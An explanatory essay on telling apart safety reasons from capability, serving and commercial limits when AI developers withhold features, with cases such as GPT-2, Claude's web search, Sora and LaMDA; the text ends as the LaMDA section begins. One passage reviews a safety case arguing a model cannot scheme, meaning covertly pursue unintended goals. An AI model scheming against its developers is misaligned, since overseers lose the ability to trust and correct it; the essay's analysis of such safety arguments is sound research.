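# When capability limits are described as safety choices in AI deployment

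## Why a feature may be missing, and why the stated reason matters

Anthropic's *Does Claude have access to the internet?* used to state that the company's chatbot, Claude, "is designed to be self-contained" and would answer without searching the web. This was true until Anthropic gave Claude web search.

AI developers regularly release a product without some feature, or finish a model and keep it from the public. They often give safety as the reason, and sometimes it is the only one. At other times the feature did not work yet, nobody had built the filter it needed, or the company could not afford to run it for millions of people. These cases look alike from outside. The public has the *stated reason*, the explanation the developer gave at the time, in its own words. The *binding limit* is harder to find. It is a limit that would have kept the feature back even if every other limit had gone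 away.

### Five reasons for a gap

The possible reasons, each with an invented example:

- *Capability limit*: the system cannot yet do the thing well enough for anyone to offer it, whatever people think of its safety. A travel assistant has no "book it" button because in trials it picks the wrong date one time in five.
- *Missing safeguard*: the system can do the thing, but the filter, monitor or age check that would make it acceptable does not exist or does not work yet. An image generator can already draw convincing portraits of real people, and its maker switches this off until it can tell who has consented.
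- *Serving limit*: the developer lacks the computing power, or an affordable cost per query, to offer the system widely. A video model makes good films at forty dollars a minute, so a few dozen studios get it and the public does not.
- *Principled restriction*: the developer would keep the limit even if it could lift it easily and profitably. A company never lets its companion characters ask lonely users for money, although its own trials show that users would pay.
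- *Outside cause*: a law, a contract or a competitor stands in the way. A voice assistant skips one country because of its recording law, and hides its working notes everywhere so that rivals cannot copy them.

A feature may be missing for several of these reasons at once. A developer can also honestly cite "safety" both when a safeguard is missing and when it restricts the feature on principle. The first reason no longer applies once someone builds the safeguard, while a principled restriction ends only if the developer changes its mind.

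No definition fully separates safety problems from capability problems. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is both bad at its job and dangerous, so "it isn't safe yet" and "it doesn't work yet" can both be true descriptions of the same fault. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the same overlap in research, noting that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands.

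The title of Ren and colleagues' paper refers to a related problem, safetywashing, in which a developer presents capability progress as safety progress. To see how easily this could happen, they took 26 chat models of the day and reduced their results on a dozen ability tests to one capability score per model. (The score was the first principal component, the single axis along which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation.) Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on popular safety tests followed their ranking on that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they like better. Ren and colleagues count anything under 40% as low. So a lab in 2024 could train a bigger model, see its alignment scores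 rise, and announce a safety advance.

Safetywashing presents capability progress as safety progress, whereas a developer who describes a capability limit as a safety choice presents a lack of progress as safety. Correlations across existing models can reveal the risk of safetywashing immediately, but a mislabelled capability limit may come to light only later, when the capability arrives and the developer drops the restriction.

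### How withholding became a normal option

The question arises mainly because developers don't publish everything they build. In an early and famous example from February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous and released it in steps over the year, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Giving access in steps, by model size or by group of users, is called *staged release*.

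In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used the term "structured access" for the more lasting arrangement, in which people use a model, usually over the internet, without ever receiving a copy of it. The developer sets use controls, which govern who may do what with the model. It also sets modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model without the use controls.

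Shevlane argues for this because the older practice of publishing some information and withholding the rest can leave users with either no access or full access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can allow partial access and change it later, even withdrawing a capability that turns out to be harmful.

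OpenAI's GPT-3, Shevlane's main early example, also shows why it is hard to infer a company's motives from how it restricts access. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to approved users through its own interface, partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation and partly, Shevlane writes, for commercial reasons. Requiring a login guards against misuse, but it also lets a company charge by the query and ration scarce chips, and a visitor can't tell from the login page which purpose came first.

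Such access restrictions are now routine for the strongest models. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had run a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity since February of that year.

### What depends on the reason

A developer is more likely to keep a restriction it chose on principle than a capability limit, which it is probably working to remove. Suppose a clinic picks a note-taking assistant because the assistant cannot send anything outside the building. If the vendor chose this restriction on principle, the clinic can plan around it. But if the engineers just haven't finished the export function, the clinic's privacy arrangements may last only until the next update.

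Regulators face a more formal version of the same difficulty. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries then adopted them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) works out what one might look like for advanced AI. It begins with four reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may not be the kind of person who steals (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

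The *inability argument* is the infant. It holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues break it into steps:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the system itself could bring about the disaster.
2. The team designs safe stand-in tasks, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. For a bioweapon, the stand-in might be scoring above 50% on a set of relevant questions.
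3. The system fails these tasks even after developers train it specifically to pass.
4. That extra training is good enough to bring out any hidden ability.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as inventive as the real attackers would be.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments highly for practicality and for the confidence they can give, but rate them weak on scalability, meaning how far they extend to more powerful systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, trustworthiness and eventually deference. They also want auditors to keep checking and to revoke approval if the evidence changes.

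The situation has changed quickly since 2024. In November of that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) set out how to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Seventeen months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities.

In a more recent inability case, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls it a fundamental concern that the developer is itself working to build many of the abilities that would invalidate the case. One such ability is a model's awareness of its own situation, which makes it a better product. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify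 what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found a second weakness when they tried to reuse the case for an imaginary robotics firm. The argument relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get, so it was arguably a control argument presented as an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues add that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems. A regulator who accepts an inability argument therefore needs an expiry date or a trigger for re-testing.

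Rivals care why a feature is missing because their own restraint may depend on the reason. The Next Web reported that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company with a policy like that would want to know whether a competitor chose to withhold a feature or couldn't get it working.

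A safety announcement can also spur a rival on. After Anthropic's April announcement OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models the mechanism. One lab finds proof of a hazard and may publish it; a second lab sees the warning and decides whether to speed up. Speeding up is worth *v_H* to the second lab if the first is far ahead and *v_L* if it is not. It costs *c*, plus *h* in extra accident risk now that the hazard is certain. So the second lab speeds up only if it puts the chance that the first is ahead at or above

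*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v_L*) / (*v_H* − *v_L*).

With made-up values of 10 and 2 for the two prizes, 4 for *c* and 2 for *h*, the threshold is one half. If 70% of labs that find such a hazard are far ahead, some warnings will set off a chase, even though everyone accepts that the danger is real. When the reward for reporting is modest, not every warning sets off a chase. Labs with a big lead have more to lose from a chase, so they keep quiet more often, which makes each warning weaker evidence of a lead. This result is theoretical, and Ding says that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

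### Why a safety reason is cheap to give

The labs Ding describes can prove their warnings, but most explanations for a missing feature come with no proof. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987) defines in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Such talk is not necessarily worthless.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant called Sally to explain when such talk is informative. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the employer does not. In the first version, a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one, while a low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance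 closely, so a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it. She will then claim high ability whatever the truth is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A developer explaining a missing feature often has a reason to give the same explanation whether or not it is true. Suppose one company's agent keeps failing its tests, while another company has a working agent but has decided to hold it back. Both would like the public to believe they are holding back a working agent, because that makes them look careful and suggests they have a powerful product. "We couldn't get it to work" is easier to believe, since few companies would want people to think so. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the plain meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

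Scepticism can go too far. Ignoring all talk is always consistent with the theory, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when the two sides want the same thing. Developers have some reasons to be truthful, such as customers who plan around what they say, but their interests only partly match their audience's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with less incentive to prevent them. Farrell and Rabin cover partly shared interests in a third version of their example, in which the speaker, Sally, wants to exaggerate only a little. Her talk still carries information, but only if it is vague. A statement like "We're taking the time to get this right" is roughly what one would expect under that model.

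One remedy is to make the claim checkable, though that takes access to non-public information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the bar at enough confidence "to rule out deception, not just error". The other is a *costly signal*, an act that would be too expensive for a developer that did not mean what it said. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted such signals in AI into four kinds:

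| Kind of signal | How the cost works | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | The sender pays if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays at the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | The sender goes on paying in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front and can earn it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

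Holding back a finished product for safety is a costly signal only if the developer gives up revenue by doing so, which requires a product that works and enough chips to serve it. If the product fails its tests, the developer loses nothing by withholding it, and the safety claim carries little weight as evidence. Readers therefore need some idea of what the product could do at the time to judge the announcement.

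Speaking is a useful signal only if it does more harm to a lab that is pretending to have a lead than to a lab that has one. Speaking does risk provoking a rival, but in Ding's model that risk does the most harm to the lab with a real lead to protect, so it doesn't make the signal useful.

A promise to withhold a feature can also weaken over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI against them, and two of the difficulties it describes apply fairly well to companies. One is the *power shift*, in which a promise is made before the capability exists, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside what the capability later offers. The other is the *type shift*, in which the people in charge change or the same people come to want different things. A company that promises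 not to offer a feature nobody can build yet gives up no revenue, and the executives who made the promise may be gone by the time keeping it costs the company money.

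## Recording what was restricted and what reason was given

Companies edit their web pages and spokespeople change jobs, so anyone who wants to judge a safety claim should first copy it down. A useful record includes the restriction, the date, the exact wording of the claim, who wrote or said it, and where it appeared.

A short label can make a restriction sound broader than it was. Before March 2025 Claude could not search the web or open a link, but "no internet" would be too broad because users could paste in text from a website and ask Claude to work on it. Calling GPT-2 "unreleased" in February 2019 would also be too broad, since OpenAI withheld the largest version, along with its training data and training code, but published a much smaller one.

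Dates can also be hard to pin down. Anthropic's help page on internet access was dated only "Updated this week", so a saved copy doesn't show how long the company had used that wording. Companies also add to old posts. OpenAI put a May 2019 update at the bottom of its February announcement of GPT-2, and Anthropic put a May 2025 update at the top of a post from March. It helps to record the day someone saved the page as well as the date at the top.

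The next job is to sort the statement. Most fall into one of four kinds:

- Safety alone: the developer cites danger and nothing else, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.
- A mixed list: the developer names safety alongside other reasons, such as unfinished work or a shortage of chips.
- Neutral design language: the developer describes the product as built that way, and doesn't mention safety.
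- A safety reason supplied by others: a journalist or critic provides the reason, or a stronger version of the developer's own, and people come to remember it as the developer's.

This classification covers only the wording, and a developer that cites safety alone may be telling the truth. But the kind of statement affects what later evidence can prove. A company that cites safety alone implies that the product was otherwise ready, so a leaked memo about failed tests would count against it. The same memo would count much less against a company that had listed unfinished work among its reasons. A company that used design language gave no safety reason to disprove, and nobody can fairly hold a company to a phrase that a newspaper made up.

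### Design language: Claude's missing web search

Anthropic's help page uses the phrase "designed to be self-contained" and never mentions safety. It gives little reason for the restriction, since it leaves out the purpose of the design.

Anthropic launched web search for Claude on 20 March 2025, at first as a preview for paying users in the United States. The launch post, *Claude can now search the web* (2025), promotes the feature as making answers more current and accurate, with citations that users can check. It does not explain why Claude had lacked search until then or what had changed.

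The closest thing to an explanation came from Scott White, Anthropic's product lead for Claude, in an interview just before the launch for The Verge's *Anthropic's chatbot Claude can finally search the web now*. "We're doing a lot of these things in parallel," White said. He added, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the problem was complex because such features are so deeply integrated with the model. These remarks describe unfinished engineering and competing projects, and do not mention danger. The reporter later raises the risk of bad answers, recalling that Google's AI search summaries once recommended putting glue on pizza, but a record should not attribute that concern to White.

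TechCrunch, a technology news site, interpreted the help page differently. Its report, which BusinessGhana republished, called the "self-contained" phrase Anthropic's previous "argument against" web search and described the launch as a reversal. That implies Anthropic had held a position against search and then given it up, but the help page only describes the product. TechCrunch also said that competitive pressure had "no doubt" played a part. This is a reasonable guess, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could all search already, as Willison (2025) pointed out on launch day in *Claude can now search the web*. It is still a guess, so the record should attribute it to TechCrunch.

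A sceptic could say that the word "designed" made an unfinished feature sound like a decision. Anthropic has a reputation for stressing safety, so readers could easily assume that safety was the reason. A German report on the launch, heise online's *Anthropic*, shows how easily the two can be linked. It described the company as committed to trustworthy and secure AI, and in the next sentence called it unclear why Claude had only now got access to the web. A more charitable reading is that customers wanted to know why Claude wouldn't open their links, and "self-contained" was a short way of telling them that the product had no connection to the web. The rest of the page recommends pasting in the text instead, which fits this reading somewhat better.

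Claude's missing search is a poor example of a capability limit that a developer described as a safety choice, because Anthropic didn't give safety as the reason in the help page, the launch post or White's remarks to The Verge. It may have done so in an older interview. A record should therefore list the sources its compiler checked, so that the next person knows where else to look.

The entry should also include The Verge's observation that Perplexity, a search company, was already using Claude models to search the web. The models could evidently work with search results in another company's product, which makes it less likely that the models themselves held search back. White's answer is compatible with this, because connecting search to Anthropic's own app could still have been slow work.

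### A reason supplied by others: GPT-2

Unlike Anthropic's help page, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), gave a safety reason. OpenAI attributed its decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The possible misuses it listed included misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

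The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) reported in the Independent, a British newspaper, that the software's creators had called it too dangerous to make public. The article quotes OpenAI at some length, but the phrase doesn't appear in the quotations or in OpenAI's post.

The newspaper's phrase, "too dangerous to release," is a judgment about the model, whereas OpenAI had expressed a worry about what people might do with such models and wanted to try out a way of publishing them. If OpenAI had made that judgment, the full release nine months later would look like an admission of error. But OpenAI had only expressed concerns and announced a review, so it could release the model without contradicting itself. GPT-2 therefore needs two entries in the record, with OpenAI's own words under "safety alone" and the newspaper's phrase under "reasons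 supplied by others."

OpenAI introduced the staged release in May. According to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Sizes are given in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Largest version open to the public | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
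| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 117 million (later restated as 124 million) | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 345 million (later restated as 355 million) | More risk of misuse than with the smallest version, but substantially less than with the largest |
| August | 774 million (762 million in the May update) | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
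| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(The restated sizes are a small trap. Someone working from press reports could easily count seven versions of GPT-2 where there were four.)

OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers during these months, and their results were mixed. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

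By November, Cornell had scored the credibility of output from the different sizes of GPT-2 out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It also wanted to help researchers detect GPT-2's output and to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Other developers had already released larger models since August.

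OpenAI reported that it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had seen no code, documentation or actual cases of such misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable. One of its partners, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by training it further on their own material. The centre trained it on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and produced synthetic propaganda for each.

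In May, OpenAI said it hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish larger models, though it never promised to wait for a good detector. In August it estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Its own detector in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without other evidence. An entry for November should therefore note that OpenAI released the full model while detection was still unsolved.

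Outside opinion of OpenAI's decision was divided early on. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Much of the fanfare came from a phrase that wasn't in OpenAI's announcement, although the announcement did say "we are not releasing the trained model", which was likely to attract headlines.

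### Mixed lists: ChatGPT's voice mode and Sora

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an "advanced Voice Mode" for ChatGPT, with fast, natural spoken replies. It had planned to give the feature to a small group of subscribers in late June. On 25 June (Engadget, *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants*, 2024), the company posted on X that it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". The full statement, in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT's upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024), lists three pieces of remaining work, only one of them plainly about safety.

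OpenAI gave a similar list of reasons for delaying Sora, its video generator, which it previewed in February 2024 and released on 9 December. On the February page, OpenAI described the model's weaknesses, such as a person biting a cookie that afterwards has no bite mark, and under a separate heading it promised "several important safety steps" before release. On 31 October, during a question session on Reddit, chief product officer Kevin Weil gave all the reasons for the delay in one sentence, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* quotes.

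The items in both lists correspond roughly to three of the limits defined earlier:

| Type of limit | Voice mode, June 2024 | Sora, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability limit | "improving the user experience" | "perfect the model" |
| Missing safeguard | "improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content" | "get safety/impersonation/other things right" |
| Serving limit | "preparing our infrastructure to scale to millions" | "scale compute" |

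Some of the stated reasons are imprecise. "User experience" could cover anything from slow replies to a badly placed button. OpenAI introduced the refusal work with "for example", so the voice list may be incomplete. It ended by making the timetable depend on a "high safety and reliability bar", which combines two standards. Neither list ranks its items, and a reader can't tell whether the safety work would have taken a week or the whole delay.

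A list that mixes safety with other reasons can still be more informative than a statement that cites safety alone. With "perfect the model", OpenAI admitted that Sora wasn't good enough yet, which is fairly credible because it is unflattering. "Scale to millions" is less of an admission, because OpenAI was also advertising how many customers it expects.

What OpenAI did next was consistent with Weil's list, as far as it goes. According to Crouse (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora*, the December product was a new version, Sora Turbo, which OpenAI intended to be faster and safer than the one it had shown in February. OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, discusses the misuse of people's likenesses, which matches the "impersonation" in Weil's answer. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, which has been unavailable since April 2026, as a notice from OpenAI records.)

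A product may need several entries because the reasons can change over time. In the June statement, OpenAI also said it was working separately on video and screen sharing for voice mode. In the October session, a user asked when the vision feature would arrive and why GPT-5 and the full version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, were taking so long. According to AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024), Sam Altman answered that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors, that the models had become complex, and that the company faced hard decisions about computing power. He had no date for vision and didn't mention safety. It would be a mistake to record June's "safety and reliability bar" as the reason vision was still missing in October, or to conclude from Altman's answer that the safety work was finished.

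### Common recording errors

The most common error is paraphrasing the reason given. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had delayed voice mode by a month "for safety reasons", although the same short item also mentions user experience and infrastructure. The web address of Bloomberg's (2024) story mentions only "safety issues", but according to the story's first sentence, OpenAI was making sure the feature could "safely and effectively" handle requests from millions of users. Anyone who read only the short versions would record safety as the sole reason instead of one of several.

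Paraphrase can also omit safety as a reason. PYMNTS quoted all of Weil's reasons for Sora's delay, including safety, but its headline was about computing capacity. It also reported that a capacity shortage would delay Advanced Voice Mode, although Altman had been asked about the vision feature. In June, Engadget made a different error about that feature, reporting that it would not arrive until the autumn. OpenAI had given no date and had promised only to keep people posted.

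An old paraphrase can turn into a quotation. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published in 2026, opens by stating that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", putting the newspaper phrase in quotation marks as if it were the company's own. TechTrenches' account of the model being held back as too dangerous is also closer to the headlines than to OpenAI's post. The Decoder's article also states that the feared harms never materialised, a much stronger claim than OpenAI's report of no strong evidence so far. The remedy is to find the original or, if that isn't possible, to record who was quoting whom.

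Developers sometimes change the reasons they give for a decision years later. By March 2025, OpenAI had a new account of the GPT-2 decision. It explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it made sense to practise on weak systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example.

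Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped write the 2019 announcement and later rejected this account. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports Brundage's reply that "none of it" rested on expecting a sudden jump. He argued that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one was an early form of what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and improves its safety measures by watching how people use them. He worried that the new account made caution look alarmist unless someone could prove an imminent danger.

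The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The announcement is about misuse and publication norms, and doesn't mention AGI. One piece of evidence supports OpenAI. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that a field capable of building AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating that evidence. This is fairly close to practising for AGI, although Clark didn't mention a sudden jump in that passage. By 2025 both parties had a stake in the argument, since OpenAI was defending its current approach and Brundage his own past work. Their accounts should go into the record as statements from 2025, and the 2019 entry should stay unchanged.

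A third error is to treat a spokesperson's aside as company policy. In the Reddit session, a user asked Altman why OpenAI had moved from open models towards closed ones. He replied that, given what the company was good at, offering services gave it "an easier way to hit the safety threshold we want to hit", and that he would like to open-source more in future. Recording this as "OpenAI keeps its models closed for safety" would overstate his reply, because he was answering a stranger in a few lines and mixed safety with the company's commercial strengths. AIwire also lightly edited the answers it printed, so the wording needs checking against Reddit.

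White told The Verge that Anthropic planned to bring search to free users and more countries in the "next couple of weeks". Anthropic announced worldwide availability on all plans on 27 May, almost ten weeks after the launch. White had given a forecast, so it would be unfair to count the delay as a broken commitment.

A statement is closer to policy when the company publishes it under its own name and says what would change its decision. OpenAI's August 2019 post on GPT-2 came reasonably close. The company planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a finding by one of its research partners or malicious use of the version it had just released might change the plan.

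## Finding out which limit held the feature back

A developer can give a true reason for holding back a feature even though a different reason made the difference. Two questions help to separate them:

1. Would the developer have withheld the feature if it had worked and been cheap to serve?
2. Would the developer have withheld the feature if someone had solved the safety concern?

The first question considers only the safety concern, and the second considers only the practical limits, meaning capability and serving limits. Both exclude all other reasons for holding the feature back, such as laws, contracts and shareholder concerns. Otherwise, a company that was only afraid of a lawsuit would get a "yes" to both questions and appear to have both a safety concern and a practical limit.

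The answers make four cells. In this invented example, a company has built a tool that copies people's voices and hasn't released it.

| | Practical limits would be enough | Practical limits would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safety would be enough** | *Both (overdetermined).* The copies sound robotic, and the company wouldn't release good ones without a consent check. | *Safety alone.* The copies are good and cheap, and the company is waiting for a consent check. |
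| **Safety would not be enough** | *Practical limits alone.* The copies sound robotic. The company would release good ones tomorrow, with or without a check. | *Neither.* The copies are good and cheap, and the company is happy to do without a check, but its biggest customer employs voice actors and objects. |

People who hear that a company withheld a product for safety probably assume that safety is the only reason. If only practical limits are holding the product back, the company may still sincerely worry about misuse, but that worry isn't what stops the release. If safety concerns and practical limits would each be enough to stop the release, the safety reason is true but incomplete. In that case, the engineers could fix the robotic voice and the company would still withhold the product.

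When neither the safety concern nor the capability limit was enough on its own to hold the feature back, there was usually some other motive, such as a customer's objection. But two weak reasons can also add up, and a company that would accept either a mild safety concern or a mediocre voice might refuse to launch a product with both.

Sometimes nobody can answer the two questions separately. In 2015 Google's Photos service labelled images of a Black software developer and a friend as "gorillas". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal, reports that three years later Google said it hadn't fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey". Accurate labels would have ended both the capability problem and the offence, so it makes little sense to ask what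 Google would have done if it had solved only one of them.

### Updating on evidence

Outsiders rarely get a direct answer to either question, but they can use Bayes' rule to work out which cells have become more likely. They start by giving each cell a *prior*, its probability before they see the evidence. They then multiply each prior by their estimate of how probable the evidence would be if that cell were the true one, and rescale the four products to add up to 100%.

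Suppose it emerges that staff at the voice company have used the tool for months to narrate training videos. With made-up numbers:

| Cell | Prior | Probability of this evidence | Product | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety alone | 30% | 80% | 24% | 57% |
| Practical limits alone | 30% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Both | 30% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Neither | 10% | 60% | 6% | 14% |

Writing the numbers down makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone might object that employees will tolerate a robotic voice in a training video, and raise the two 20% figures to 60%. "Safety alone" then rises only from 30% to 36%, so nearly all of the original conclusion depended on how much the staff would mind the voice.

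Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation can't help identify which limit held a feature back. A safety reason that nobody can check is almost as little help, because a developer could easily give it whether or not safety was the actual limit.

### Why one limit has to disappear first

Outsiders learn very little from the voice tool's absence while it both sounds robotic and lacks safeguards, but they learn more if one problem is fixed before the other.

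Suppose the copies start to sound natural at an affordable cost in April, and the consent check is ready in September. If the company launches in April without the check, the safety concern wasn't holding the feature back. If it waits until September, practical limits alone can't explain the delay, and the safety concern is much more likely to have been a reason for it.

We can answer only the first question, even from the September launch. The practical limits were gone by April, before the consent check was finished, so nobody saw what the company would have done with a finished check and a robotic voice. If the check and the practical fixes arrive in the same update, the launch is consistent with almost any explanation.

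Two things make it harder to tell which limit held a feature back. Companies don't usually announce when a feature starts to work, so outsiders have to estimate the date from indirect evidence. Another change during the wait, such as a rival's launch, may also make the company keener to release.

### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

If several rivals already sell a feature, it is probably technically possible, so a capability limit is a less likely reason for holding it back. But the rivals may have lower standards, or less to lose. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The company promised new limits that same month, after users reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged replies, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The launch showed that a company could release such a chatbot, but it was weak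 evidence that the technology was ready.

A developer's internal use is better evidence that its own version works. Google said in August 2022 that it had tested its chatbot LaMDA internally for a year, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen*. But employees are more forgiving of faults because they know what the system is bad at, and there are few enough of them that serving costs hardly matter. A Google spokesman told Fox Business that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

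Price is an unreliable guide to serving limits. A high price may reflect scarce chips or what customers are willing to pay, and a low price can conceal a subsidy. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, repeats an estimate that a $200 subscription bought about $8,000 worth of Claude use, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex. Those figures value the use at what it would otherwise sell for, so they probably overstate what it cost the companies. A direct statement about costs is more useful. In February 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary keyword search, according to The Japan Times (2023).

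Outages are also evidence about serving limits. If a service fails whenever demand rises, its owner may well be short of computing power. But a faulty software update can take down a service that has plenty of chips. The absence of outages is even harder to interpret, because a company may be avoiding them by admitting only a few customers.

Leaked drafts can be valuable because people often write them before the company settles on a public explanation, but they may be out of date or represent only one team's view. For example, two reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Google's chatbot Bard, which opened to the public in March 2023, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times story republished by Communications Today. People familiar with the process said that the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played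 down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. A reader would need both the first and last versions to see that reviewers had objected to the launch but that Google hadn't adopted their view.

Staff statements have a similar weakness because each employee sees only part of the decision. Employees who talk to journalists may also be unhappier than most, and spokespeople are paid to sound satisfied.

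Competitors understand the technology but gain from making a rival look slow or dishonest, as when Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Some witnesses are both former staff and competitors, such as Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google while it was holding LaMDA back and later became head of Microsoft's AI division. He told ITPro that LaMDA was "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and that he and others were frustrated because they couldn't launch it. Suleyman had seen the system, so his account is useful evidence that it could hold a conversation. It is weaker evidence that Google was wrong to wait, since he now works for a rival and the story makes his judgment look good.

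### Google's chatbot: LaMDA and Bard

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) is a good historical case. Google refused for years to release it, then launched a version within months of a rival's success, and many of the people involved have since explained why.

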